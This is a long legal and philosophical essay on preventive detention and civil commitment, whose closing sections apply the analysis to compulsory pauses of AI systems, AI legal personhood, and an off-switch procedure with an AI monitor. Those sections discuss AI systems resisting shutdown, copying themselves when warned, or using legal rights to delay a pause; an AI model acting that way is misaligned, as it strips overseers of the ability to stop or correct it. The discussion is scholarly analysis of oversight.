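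Morse accepts quarantine but regards it as a different kind of measure, directed at microorganisms, with the loss of freedom as an unwelcome side effect. A traveller with an airborne disease endangers people by breathing, whatever she decides to do, while the diarist endangers them only if she decides to kill. The traveller also fits the third step of the argument from responsibility, because she is a responsible adult but is not responsible for this danger.

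The distinction is less clear for diseases that spread through conduct. A cook who carries typhoid, for example, might infect people only when she prepares their food, and she could choose another job. If health officials confine her because they expect her to go on cooking, they are predicting a choice, just as they would be with the diarist. Morse concedes that some transmission of disease may count as dangerous conduct, and if so, his argument would protect the cook too. That position is consistent, but many people who support quarantine would not accept it.

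Douglas (2019), in *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, points out that preventive detention and quarantine have much in common. Both restrict people's freedom of movement and association. Douglas considers detainees who have already served whatever detention they deserved. Like people in quarantine, they are normally more or less fully autonomous, and they don't deserve further confinement.

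Despite these similarities, preventive detention usually lasts longer than quarantine and depends on weaker evidence. Officials quarantine people who have merely been near an infection, and many turn out to be healthy. That is tolerable because the confinement normally ends within days or weeks, once the danger has passed. The diarist's detention has no comparable end date, and no laboratory can test whether she has changed her mind. The analogy therefore supports detaining her only if the evidence is very strong, nothing milder would work, and the state keeps checking whether she is still dangerous. Watching her closely and warning the colleagues would be expensive but might be enough, and the analogy does not justify detaining her before the state has tried them.

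### A model without desert

The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso, who are sceptics about free will, extend the comparison with quarantine to convicted criminals. On their view, people's actions ultimately result from factors beyond their control, so nobody deserves to suffer for a crime in the basic sense that retributive punishment requires. They argue that the state may still confine dangerous offenders, for the same reason that it may quarantine a patient or a person may use force against a blameless attacker. But the threat must be serious, and the state must use the least restrictive measure that works and protect the welfare of those it holds. Caruso adds that the state should reduce the social causes of crime, much as a health department cleans the water supply.

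Farina, Lavazza and Levin's *Pushing the boundaries of the quarantine model* treats the two philosophers' versions as largely the same theory. Its supporters present the theory as a more humane response to crime than existing prisons. But a theory without desert has trouble explaining why the diarist should be free while an equally dangerous murderer is not. Under such a theory, the murderer's crime matters mainly as evidence of danger, and the evidence against the diarist is assumed to be just as good.

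A supporter of the model could still insist on a conviction as a safeguard. A government with the power to confine anyone it considered dangerous might use that power against opponents, and searching for dangerous people would require extensive spying, including on private diaries. These are good reasons for a general rule, but they don't explain what is wrong with detaining the diarist once her sister has already handed over the diary and the prediction is sound.

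In *Hard Determinism and Punishment*, Saul Smilansky, a philosopher at the University of Haifa, argues that confining people who don't deserve it would also be ruinously expensive. If no prisoner deserves hardship, society must compensate each one for what he loses, which is nearly everything. Prisons would have to be extremely pleasant, an arrangement Smilansky calls "funishment". But pleasant prisons would deter few people, so crime would rise, and society would have more people to confine and compensate. He concludes that nobody could seriously practice hard determinism, the view that determinism is true and rules out free will, and that trying to would be bad even by hard determinists' own standards.

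In *Crime Protection and Compassion*, Pereboom (2021) allows the state to deter people to a limited extent by example, provided it never treats anyone merely as a means. He thinks a workable system probably has to do so. This reduces the problem Smilansky describes, but the more unpleasant the state makes confinement to deter people, the less it resembles quarantine.

The argument for compensation is clearest for the diarist, whom even a firm believer in desert must regard as innocent. Treating a few innocent detainees generously would hardly weaken deterrence, because ordinary prisons would still exist for people who committed crimes. Paying the detainees well would also give officials a reason to release them promptly. Neither the Bail Reform Act nor the Kansas statute provides for such payments, although American courts pay jurors at least a small fee for their time. If these detainees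 are giving up their liberty for other people's safety, it is hard to see why they should be paid less than jurors.

### Open detention or open punishment

Paul Robinson, a criminal law scholar, is more concerned with how states already detain dangerous people while claiming to punish them, for example under "three strikes" laws. In *Punishing Dangerousness*, Robinson (2001) considers preventing crime a worthy goal but thinks criminal justice is the wrong system for it. Sentences based on danger are often longer than people deserve. The chapter *Incapacitation of the Dangerous* argues that regular injustice of this kind damages the law's moral credibility with the public, making it less effective at controlling crime.

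Robinson also thinks criminal justice is a costly and ineffective way to detain people preventively. A judge who gives a man of 25 a fixed thirty-year sentence has to guess how dangerous he will be at 50. In an openly civil system, officials could reassess his dangerousness each year and would have no reason to make the conditions harsh. Robinson would therefore have criminal courts sentence people without regard to incapacitation, and a separate civil system detain people who are dangerous.

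Robinson's proposal is close to the opposite of Kennedy's suggestion in *Hendricks* that the criminal system should decide whether such a man spends his life in custody. The proposal is more candid, but Kansas's separate civil system discharged very few people in its first twenty years, which illustrates the risks. Although Robinson is mainly concerned with dangerous offenders, an open system would also have difficulty excluding the diarist, because if danger is the reason for detention, a conviction is only one kind of evidence for it.

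In *Lifting the Cloak*, the legal philosopher Douglas Husak (2011) would treat preventive detention as a form of punishment. He agrees with critics that existing systems often ignore legality and desert, but argues that anyone who objects to preventive detention in principle will usually have to object to state punishment too. For example, the objection that predictions are sometimes wrong also applies to verdicts. Husak thinks that punishment can also aim to prevent crime, provided the person is culpable, and that some forms of preventive detention would be defensible with suitable changes.

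His comparison of the two kinds of error seems only partly right. A jury that convicts the wrong person has made a mistake about something that happened, and new evidence may expose it. If the state detains the diarist and she kills nobody, no evidence can show whether she would have killed someone if free, so a mistaken prediction is much harder for its victim to correct.

Treating detention as punishment would help Hendricks, whom Kansas confined under a law passed after his crimes. The diarist would normally benefit too, because she has done nothing culpable beyond writing down what she wanted to do. A legislature could make it a crime to buy a weapon with the intention of killing someone, and the police could then arrest her in the shop. But making her private resolve a crime would mean punishing thoughts. Husak would relax the culpability requirement if the stakes were high enough, though,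 and several probable deaths might qualify. In that case, his view would permit the same detention as an openly civil system, except that he would call it punishment.

Carol Steiker, a law professor at Harvard, argued in a 1998 article, *The Limits of the Preventive State*, that lawyers had thought hard about the limits on the state when it investigates and punishes crime, but much less about the limits when it tries to prevent crime. Her complaint fits the cases well. Courts ask whether detention is punishment, and if they decide it is not, the detainee loses the protection of a developed body of law and has only the less definite protection of due process. For the diarist, the more useful questions are how likely and how serious the harm must be and how long the state may hold her, and adopting Robinson's label or Husak's does not settle them.

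### Equally dangerous people

In *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), Mayson approaches those questions by comparing people who face charges with people who don't. At the time, about half a million people were awaiting trial in American jails on any given day. Many states were replacing money bail with statistical tools that estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, so someone had to decide how much risk justified detention.

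The tools' "high risk" groups were not very dangerous by the diarist's standard. Defendants in the top bracket of the federal tool had a 10% chance of being arrested again for any crime before trial. Florida's high-risk defendants had a 16% chance over six months. The Public Safety Assessment, the most widely used tool in state courts, flagged some people as likely to be violent, and about 8% of them were arrested on a violent charge within six months.

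Mayson then imagines a state that runs such a tool on everyone who visits its Department of Motor Vehicles, using criminal records and other official data. The state briefly detains each visitor with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months. In *Preventive Confinement*, Dershowitz (1973) described a similar science fiction device, a "sanity meter" in public places that scored people's potential for dangerous conduct from zero to ten. Most people would object to detaining these visitors, yet a state may propose to detain defendants who present the same risk.

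Mayson finds no clear constitutional, moral or practical basis for treating defendants differently from equally dangerous motorists, and concludes that the state should need the same level of risk to detain either. A pending charge is some evidence of danger, but the risk estimate already includes that evidence. The charge might also suggest that a defendant has done something wrong and so has a weaker claim to liberty, but no court has yet found him guilty. Detention before trial has a natural end, but a state could also put a time limit on detaining motorists. Marshall and Stevens took a similar view of the charge in their *Salerno* dissents.

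Her principle concerns only danger to the public. A state may still have special reasons to hold a defendant who would flee or threaten a witness, since those risks arise from the trial. The principle also leaves open whether the diarist should be free. If a four-in-five chance of killing is not enough to detain the diarist, an 8% chance of arrest for violence cannot be enough to detain a defendant. But a legislature that wanted to keep detaining defendants could satisfy the principle by detaining more people who face no charge.

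That second possibility is a real danger, although voters would probably resist a law that could jail them after they renewed a driving licence. They have much less reason to worry about a law that applies only to defendants. If Mayson is right, detaining defendants as dangerous raises the constitutional difficulties that the government conceded in *Salerno* about imprisoning people outside the criminal process.

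## Which protections the regulatory label removes and which remain

Classing detention as regulatory usually does less harm to a defendant awaiting trial than to someone facing civil commitment. The defendant will still get a criminal trial with all the usual rights, and the label affects only whether the government can hold him until then. A man committed under the Kansas Act has no criminal trial ahead of him, so if he lacks a protection at the commitment hearing, he may never get it.

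### The standard of proof and the jury

The Constitution doesn't mention proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but the Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that due process requires it in criminal cases. The Court applied the same standard to juvenile delinquency hearings, holding that a state's "civil labels and good intentions" did not remove the need for it.

Frank O'Neal Addington wanted the same standard for civil commitment. He had been in and out of Texas mental hospitals since 1969. In December 1975 police arrested him for threatening to assault his mother, and she petitioned to have him committed indefinitely. Addington admitted that he was mentally ill but denied that he was probably dangerous. After a six-day trial, the judge told the jury to require "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence, and the jury found that he needed to be hospitalized.

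In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), Chief Justice Burger explained that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. In a dispute over money, they share that risk about equally, so the claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. A patient facing civil commitment may lose his liberty and has more at stake than the state, so *Addington* held that the state must prove its case by clear and convincing evidence.

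Burger gave several reasons for not requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Commitment was not punishment, and doctors, relatives and friends would have continuing opportunities to correct a mistake. Leaving a seriously ill person untreated was not clearly better than committing a healthy one. A criminal jury decides whether something happened, whereas psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove illness and danger to that standard. The argument about leaving people untreated depends on the patient needing care, so it does not support a lower standard for a healthy defendant detained under the Bail Reform Act.

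The Sixth Amendment guarantees a jury only in criminal prosecutions, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Involuntary Civil Commitment* (2023), courts have not found a right to a jury in civil commitment elsewhere in the Constitution. Due process entitles juveniles accused of delinquency to proof beyond a reasonable doubt but not to a jury.

### Allen v. Illinois

The leading case on self-incrimination began in Peoria County, Illinois, where prosecutors charged Terry Allen with unlawful restraint and deviate sexual assault and petitioned to have him declared a "sexually dangerous person". A judge dismissed the charges for lack of probable cause, but prosecutors obtained an indictment and revived the petition. They had to prove that Allen had had a mental disorder for at least a year, had a propensity to commit sex offences, and had shown that propensity through at least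 one assault or attempt.

The judge ordered Allen to be examined by two psychiatrists. At the bench trial, Allen objected that the psychiatrists had obtained information from him in violation of his privilege against self-incrimination. The judge excluded his statements but let both psychiatrists give opinions based on them. Excluding the statements protected Allen very little, since the opinions were what the state needed. Both psychiatrists said he was mentally ill and inclined to commit sexual assaults. The alleged victim also testified, and the judge found Allen sexually dangerous.

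The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that finding 5–4 in *Allen v. Illinois* (1986). Anyone may refuse to answer official questions, even in a civil case, if the answers might incriminate him in a later prosecution. The Illinois courts had already barred the use of Allen's answers in any later criminal case, so he had to argue that the commitment proceeding was itself criminal, which would have let him refuse to answer at all.

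Rehnquist, writing for the majority, started with the act's statement that its proceedings were "civil in nature" and found no clear proof to the contrary. Illinois had to provide treatment, and Allen could apply for release at any time, though he would have to prove he was no longer dangerous. The state used the past assault mainly as evidence of his mental condition and future behaviour. Illinois had also given him a lawyer, the right to demand a jury, and a standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but Rehnquist held that adding some criminal safeguards does not turn a civil proceeding into a prosecution.

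Allen pointed out that he would be held in a psychiatric centre within the maximum-security prison complex at Menard, alongside convicts who needed psychiatric care. He relied on *In re Gault* (1967), where the Court had said that nobody threatened with a loss of liberty could be compelled to testify against himself. Rehnquist replied that this broad statement was "plainly not good law". He accepted that the case might have been different if Allen had shown that Illinois treated people like him in essentially the same way as felons who needed no psychiatric care. But the record contained almost no evidence about conditions at the centre.

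Allen also argued that due process gave him the privilege even if the proceeding was civil. Rehnquist answered that due process requires procedural safeguards to prevent mistakes, while the privilege exists for other reasons. Letting Allen stay silent might even have made the finding less accurate, because the psychiatrists would have had less information.

Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the proceeding was criminal because it depended on the criminal law at every stage. Only a prosecutor could start it, and only against someone already charged with a crime. The prosecutor had to prove a sexual offence or an attempt, and if the prosecutor succeeded, the person went into the custody of the prison system. The consequences could also be worse than those of a conviction. Another man, Stachulak, faced a charge with a maximum sentence of less than a year, but Illinois used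 the act instead and had held him at Menard for five years by the time an appeals court considered his case.

Stevens warned that a state could create a "shadow criminal law" by passing similar "dangerous person" statutes for many other crimes. He also rejected the argument that psychiatrists could not work without compelled answers, because Illinois let patients in ordinary civil commitment proceedings remain silent and a state commission had found that this did not seriously hinder commitment. Allen therefore had less protection than either a criminal defendant or an ordinary psychiatric patient. The majority had no good answer to this, although this disparity weakens the case for compelling answers more than it proves that the proceeding was criminal.

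Stevens also doubted that compelled answers were always reliable. One psychiatrist reported that Allen wanted to be found sexually dangerous rather than face a criminal trial, and that he sometimes seemed to be lying. According to the report, Allen had admitted to sexual intercourse that the victim said had not happened. A person who exaggerates to avoid a trial may persuade a psychiatrist that he is more dangerous than he is.

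Thomas relied on *Allen* several times in *Hendricks*, but the Illinois act differed from the Kansas act in an important way. When a court discharged someone under the Illinois act, it also had to quash the charges on which his detention had been based, so commitment could replace a prosecution. Hendricks was committed after a prison term, and he still had to answer the state's questions.

### Second punishments, retroactive laws and prison conditions

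The bans on double jeopardy and ex post facto laws almost entirely stop applying once a court classifies confinement as civil, which is why Hendricks lost on both claims. Similarly, a defendant's time in jail before trial does not count as a first punishment, so the government can still try and sentence him on the same charge.

The Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment protects people who have been convicted. Detainees rely on due process instead, which in principle protects them better because it bars the government from punishing them at all. But convicts usually have sentences with end dates, and they can ask a court to strike down a sentence as grossly disproportionate to the crime. People in civil commitment cannot make that argument, because the state does not claim that their detention is proportionate to a crime.

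### Witnesses and lawyers

A criminal defendant has a Sixth Amendment right to confront the witnesses against him. In *Salerno*, the US Supreme Court counted the chance to cross-examine at a detention hearing as a safeguard, but that chance helps a defendant little if the prosecutor relies on a proffer and calls no witnesses.

Due process can restore some of the protections that the regulatory label removes. In *Vitek v. Jones* (1980), a prisoner objected to his transfer from a state prison to a mental hospital. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to written notice and a hearing at which he could call witnesses and cross-examine the state's. The Court reasoned that his conviction allowed the state to imprison him but did not establish that he was mentally ill.

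The right to a lawyer is less settled. A criminal defendant who faces prison and cannot afford a lawyer gets one at public expense. Four justices in *Vitek* would have given the prisoner a lawyer, but Justice Lewis Powell thought other competent help would be enough. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never decided whether people facing ordinary civil commitment have a constitutional right to appointed counsel. A federal appeals court recognised the right in *Heryford v. Parker* (1968), holding that the likelihood of involuntary confinement mattered more than the word "civil". In 2011 the Minnesota Court of Appeals refused to follow that decision in the case of a man whose lawyer missed the deadline for appealing his commitment.

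Many states provide lawyers anyway. Few people can cross-examine a psychiatrist effectively without a lawyer, particularly if the state is trying to prove that they are seriously ill.

### Protections restored by statute

A legislature can give detainees rights that the Constitution does not require, and Kansas has been more generous than Congress was in the Bail Reform Act. Kansas keeps the criminal standard of proof and requires any jury verdict to be unanimous, according to the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Determination that person is a sexually violent predator*. The original act also let the person facing commitment examine the state's documents and cross-examine its witnesses, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Hendricks*. Under the version in Justia's *2021 Kansas Statutes* (2021), the person can get help with expert evidence only if the court finds that the examiner's services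 are necessary and the fee is reasonable.

These rights are valuable, but a legislature can repeal them. Kansas could not abolish a robbery defendant's right to a jury, but Hendricks had no comparable guarantee. Kansas also left out the right to refuse a psychiatric evaluation, one of the protections he most needed.

### What the Constitution still guarantees

Due process entitles detainees to a fair hearing, and judges usually decide what that requires by using a test from Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a dispute over stopping a man's disability benefits. They consider:

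1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

Suppose a defendant wants the prosecutor to call a witness at his detention hearing instead of summarising her evidence. His interest in liberty weighs heavily in favour of calling her, and cross-examination might expose a lie. The prosecutor could answer that the witness needs protection and that calling her would delay the hearing. A judge might order her to appear if the case for detention depended on her evidence, but not if recordings proved the same facts.

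*Turner v. Rogers* (2011) shows how flexible the test is. A South Carolina court sentenced a parent to twelve months in jail for failing to pay child support, after a hearing where neither parent had a lawyer. The Supreme Court held that due process did not automatically entitle him to a lawyer, partly because providing one would have put the other parent at a disadvantage. But the Court ruled in his favor because the state had not given him clear notice of the critical issue and a fair chance to present and dispute evidence.

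In civil commitment, the state must also prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, the standard set in *Addington*. States may set a higher standard, but a preponderance of the evidence is not enough.

The reason for detention also limits its length. In *Jackson v. Indiana* (1972), which concerned a man committed as unfit to stand trial, Justice Blackmun wrote that the "nature and duration" of a commitment must bear some reasonable relation to its purpose. The State of Minnesota's *Civil Commitment* traces the principle back more than a century, to a Massachusetts decision about Josiah Oakes. The principle offers little protection unless someone checks whether the reason for holding a person still applies. In *Clark v. Cohen* (1986), a federal appeals court found that a woman had protested her confinement for more than 28 years without a hearing before anyone with the power to resolve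 her dispute.

Equal protection forbids a state to treat similar people differently without an adequate reason. New York offered a jury review to everyone facing civil commitment except prisoners nearing the end of their sentences. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the Supreme Court found no basis for the distinction and ruled for the prisoner. The majority in *Hendricks* later used the same reasoning against a prisoner. Equal protection does not guarantee anyone a jury, though, since New York could have complied by ending the review for everyone. The majority in *Allen* also did not discuss whether Illinois could deny Allen the right to remain silent that it gave other patients.

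Finally, a detainee in either civil or criminal detention can petition for habeas corpus, which requires the official holding her to justify the detention to a judge. In *Heryford*, the family of a man first committed as a child used it years later to challenge his confinement. But habeas corpus only gives detainees a way to enforce their other rights, and a court will deny the petition if the confinement is lawful.

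The table compares the main protections under the two laws with those in a criminal trial.

| Protection | Criminal trial | Bail Reform Act detention | Kansas Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Clear and convincing evidence of danger | Beyond a reasonable doubt, by statute |
| Jury | Yes, for serious charges | No | On request, by statute |
| Right to stay silent | Yes | Yes, because answers could incriminate him at trial | Only if answers could incriminate him in a criminal case |
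| Double jeopardy | Bars a second prosecution or punishment for the same offence | Does not bar detention before trial and a sentence afterwards | Does not bar commitment after a sentence |
| Ex post facto ban | Yes | No, if the detention is regulatory | No |
| Confronting witnesses | Yes | Can cross-examine those who appear | Can cross-examine, by statute |
| Lawyer for those who cannot pay | Yes, if imprisonment results | Yes, by statute | Yes, by statute |
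| Limit on conditions | No cruel and unusual punishment after conviction | No punishment | No punishment |
| Limit on length | The sentence | The end of the criminal case, or earlier if detention becomes punitive | The person is safe to release |

### Whether the safeguards are enough

Before *Addington*, at least one federal court gave patients facing civil commitment many of a criminal defendant's protections. *The Supreme Court Examines Civil Commitment Issues* describes *Lessard v. Schmidt* (1972), which required a probable cause hearing within 48 hours, proof beyond a reasonable doubt and a lawyer. The court also excluded hearsay and recognised the privilege against self-incrimination. *Addington* and *Allen* later held that the Constitution requires neither the criminal standard of proof nor the privilege in these proceedings.

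*Clear but Unconvincing* argues that *Addington* was wrong and that states should have to prove the case for commitment beyond a reasonable doubt. Burger's argument from uncertainty is weak. If a state cannot prove that someone is dangerous, that may be a reason to leave him at liberty rather than accept less proof. Kansas has also shown that a state can obtain commitments under the higher standard.

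However, requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt may protect people less than it appears to. Hendricks's jury had to be sure only that he was *likely* to offend again. A jury could be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that a man had a 60% chance of offending, and commit him even though he might well have harmed nobody. A stricter standard of proof requires the jury to be more confident in its estimate but doesn't raise the level of danger that justifies confinement.

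Burger's other main argument was that doctors and relatives would catch mistakes. This is more plausible for a patient whose illness responds to treatment than for someone held because of a prediction about sexual violence. A doctor can see that a patient's delusions have stopped, but a detainee's lack of offences in a locked hospital shows very little about how he would behave outside. The low number of discharges in Kansas suggests that later review is a poor substitute for an accurate initial decision.

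A deeper limitation of the *Mathews* test is that it values a safeguard mainly for preventing mistakes. A jury also lets ordinary citizens refuse to go along with officials, and the privilege against self-incrimination stops the state from making a person supply the case against himself. On Rehnquist's reasoning, the privilege has no place in the test, so even a perfectly fair hearing under *Mathews* would not replace it. *Crime and Treatment* similarly criticizes the Court in *Allen* for asking only whether the commitment was civil or criminal, and so failing to address the fundamental issues in confining mentally ill people.

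The surviving safeguards are much easier to defend for a short pretrial detention, because the defendant will soon have all the protections of a criminal trial, than for a commitment that may last for life. The Constitution does not require many of the Kansas Act's best protections, and neither *Addington* nor *Allen* would prevent the legislature from abolishing the jury and lowering the standard of proof. Thomas counted the Act's strict procedures among his reasons for finding that it was not punitive, so a detainee could argue that *Hendricks* does not cover a law without them. She would still have to show by the clearest proof that the law was punitive.

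## Who could challenge an AI pause

The constitutional protections against detention belong to persons, and no AI system is one. American law, like most legal systems, distinguishes subjects, which have rights and duties, from objects, which do not. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025), AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) notes that several American states have enacted or proposed statutes that expressly deny AI systems legal personhood.

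A compulsory pause today would therefore restrain the company that owns the model. The model would be much like the wine in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), a case that Alexander and colleagues use as an illustration. The court was only deciding who was entitled to the casks, though the title makes them sound like defendants.

A company may defend its model vigorously, since it earns nothing from a paused model. But it might accept a pause in return for a government contract, or delete the model to save money, and nobody could object on the model's behalf.

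### What a company could argue

If Congress passed a law ordering a named company to pause a named model, the company's lawyers would probably argue that the law was a bill of attainder, a punishment without trial like the ban on Communist union officers in *Brown*.

A more recent precedent is less encouraging. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The government feared that China would collect Americans' data and secretly manipulate what they saw. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* (2024).

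The judges assumed, without deciding, that the ban on attainders protects companies at all. The law named TikTok, so they only had to decide whether it was a punishment. They considered three things:

1. History: whether the law resembled measures that legislatures have traditionally used as punishment, such as confiscating property or barring someone from a profession.
2. Function: whether the law, given the burdens it imposed, could reasonably be said to serve a nonpunitive purpose.
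3. Motive: whether the legislative record showed an intention to punish.

TikTok lost on all three. The judges said that a forced sale was not confiscation and compared the law to ordinary rules barring companies from particular lines of business. They also stressed that TikTok could return to the market at any time by completing a sale. On function, TikTok had to show a burden so disproportionate that it "belies any purported nonpunitive goals", but the judges saw the law as a conventional way to remove a security risk. On motive, TikTok fell far short of the "unmistakable evidence" they required.

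Most pauses would probably survive this analysis, because they aim to prevent harm and the company can get its model back. The company's best argument would be that it cannot meet the condition for ending the pause. If the law required it to repair a known defect, it would be no worse off than TikTok. But if the law required it to prove the model safe, and nobody knew how to do that, the pause would be permanent in practice. TikTok had similarly complained that a sale was impractical, and the D.C. Circuit replied that China's export restrictions were largely to blame, whereas an AI company could blame the government that wrote the condition.

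The company would also struggle to argue that Congress should have tried something milder. TikTok had offered the government a "kill switch", a limited power to shut the platform down temporarily. Officials thought this power was too narrow and doubted that they could monitor TikTok well enough to use it, and the judges deferred to them.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the TikTok law was a punishment. Steilen (2024), in a brief supporting TikTok, used the American colonies' experience with attainders to argue that the law imposed traditional punishments. Check (2024), a lawyer at the federal cybersecurity agency, argued that TikTok bans do not punish and that judges have stretched the attainder clause beyond its text and history. A pause would test both arguments because an AI company, unlike ByteDance, would keep its model but receive no money for it.

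The ban on attainders restrains legislatures, so it would not stop an agency from ordering a pause under a general law that named nobody. In late 2026 members of Congress proposed three such laws, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act, each of which would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had passed by early December.

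### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A company that cannot use the attainder clause may still be able to show that officials were punishing it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued this in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop contractual limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 27 February, the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly explained the company's refusal, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, and his department formally designated it a supply chain risk a few days later.

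In August 2026, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism and called the measures a "public punishment". Three days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel its services, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

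In its four-page risk analysis, the Pentagon worried mainly that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the government offered no evidence that the company could. Once the military has deployed a version of Claude, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down. Ordering Anthropic to pause Claude would therefore not stop those copies, and the government would have to switch them off itself.

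Anthropic alleged retaliation under the First Amendment, so it had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for measures that would deter an ordinary person from speaking. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way regardless, and it failed. Lin did not apply the two-stage test or decide an attainder claim. A retaliation claim is useful to a company because it applies to the actions of officials as well as legislatures, and their motives are central to it. But it helps only a company that has said something the government dislikes. If regulators paused a model because it had failed a safety test, the owner would need another argument.

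Lin also held that the government had violated due process by damaging Anthropic's reputation and barring it from federal work without first giving it notice or a chance to respond. She recognised an exception for real emergencies, such as freezing a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. A model that might copy itself elsewhere if warned looks like a similar emergency, so officials could probably pause it first and hold the hearing afterwards.

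A month later the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under that statute or the Constitution, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American businesses at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360 reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

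Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The law on punishing AI companies is therefore unsettled, and neither ruling concerned an order to stop running a model.

### If an AI system had rights

If the law recognised an AI system as a person, the system could challenge a pause itself. Alexander and Simon write that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman, the physicist Max Tegmark and the historian Yuval Noah Harari oppose AI rights partly for this reason. The four worry that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system.

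Bengio has said people who demand rights for AI are making "a huge mistake". In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported his view that AI was showing signs of self-preservation and that humans should be ready to pull the plug. The next month, Tegmark and Harari held a discussion at Davos that appeared online under a title describing robot rights followed by superintelligence as "the dumbest thing we've ever done". Suleyman, whose objection covers training as well as law, argues that models will become very hard to control if developers teach them that their welfare matters, as TechSpot reported in December 2026.

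Alexander and Simon reply that American law would allow a compulsory off-switch even for an AI system with fundamental rights. They do not think any current system qualifies for such rights, and they do not recommend building one that would. They describe a ban on building such systems as a possible plan A and their own proposal as plan B.

Alexander and Simon start by distinguishing two kinds of legal person. A corporation is a person only because the state creates it, and the state can dissolve it. A human being is a natural person, whose basic rights the state recognises but cannot revoke. They think an AI system with only corporate personhood would raise no problem, because the power to dissolve a corporation is already an off-switch. This seems too hasty, because an AI system with a corporation's rights to sue and to receive notice could at least delay a pause. Anthropic, a corporation,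 persuaded a federal judge to block measures much milder than dissolution.

Natural personhood would require much more. Alexander and Simon suggest that a system might need to reason, govern itself, keep a persistent identity, have feelings or experiences, act morally and keep promises, though they leave the final list to lawmakers.

The requirement of identity makes it hard in practice to say who would bring the case. A single language model can run as an enormous number of short-lived instances on different servers, and the claimant might be the model, one instance or a character that the model adopts. A robot that stores its memory and does all its processing on its own hardware would be easier to identify.

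### Pause and deletion

Alexander and Simon assume that a natural AI person would have a right to continued existence, similar to the human right to life. It would protect the system from permanent deletion and let it keep a persistent state and a single, intact identity. They offer this as a working hypothesis because nobody yet knows what such a system would be like.

A pause would respect this right because it preserves the system's weights and state. It would restrict only the system's liberty, which a government may do for good reason after a fair procedure. Alexander and Simon compare a paused system to a person in dreamless sleep, except that the system does not age. They also point out that computers generally work in clock cycles with tiny stops between them, so a pause is just a longer stop. They think the law should treat deletion like the death penalty because it would destroy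 the system.

Residents of the Kansas programme grow old in custody, while an AI system paused for ten years would lose none of its lifespan. It could still lose future opportunities, though Alexander and Simon write that it would not. During the pause, someone else might finish its project, or the people it worked with might die. Officials might also let a painless pause run on, since the system could not complain.

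Alexander and Simon recognise that a pause could become permanent, which they treat as equivalent to deletion. They propose regular reviews at which the government might have to show that no recent safety technique would fix the system without harming its autonomy. The government might also have to pay for research into such techniques. These measures would protect a system better than the current Kansas rules protect a detainee, who must first show probable cause to believe he has changed.

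Alexander and Simon propose that a dangerous system might undergo mandatory retraining, by analogy with compulsory psychiatric care. This is harder to reconcile with the right to continued existence, because retraining changes a system's weights, and enough of it might leave a different system in place of the original. An AI with rights might reasonably prefer a long pause. Alexander and Simon accept that mandatory retraining would be controversial and want courts to examine it very closely.

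### Whether AI rights would obstruct an off-switch

Under the proposed procedure, a trusted AI system without rights of its own would watch for signs of danger and pause a dangerous system at once. Alexander and Simon suggest using Scientist AI, a design Bengio himself has proposed. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case, and an agent the paused system had chosen in advance would represent it. Because the pause would come first, the system could not stay on by asking for a hearing.

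The critics still have a point about delay. Lin had blocked the measures against Anthropic with a preliminary injunction months before her final ruling, and a rights-bearing AI could ask a judge for similar protection. If the judge wrongly granted it, the AI might do serious harm before the trial. But companies can already ask for such orders, so AI rights would worsen an existing problem.

Alexander and Simon also argue that rights could make systems easier to switch off. They rely on the "off-switch game", a mathematical model published by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2017, in which a system's willingness to be switched off depends on how much it expects to lose. A capable system that expects deletion has a strong reason to resist. If the law guarantees that it will keep its state and get a review, it may lose less by accepting a pause than by resisting. They add that most security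 professionals would rather do the paperwork for detaining a cooperative suspect than face a dangerous confrontation.

This argument works best for a system that believes the guarantee and cares mainly about surviving. A pause would still harm a system determined to finish a task this week, even if it were certain to be restarted. A system that expected to be retrained might fear a pause almost as much as deletion.

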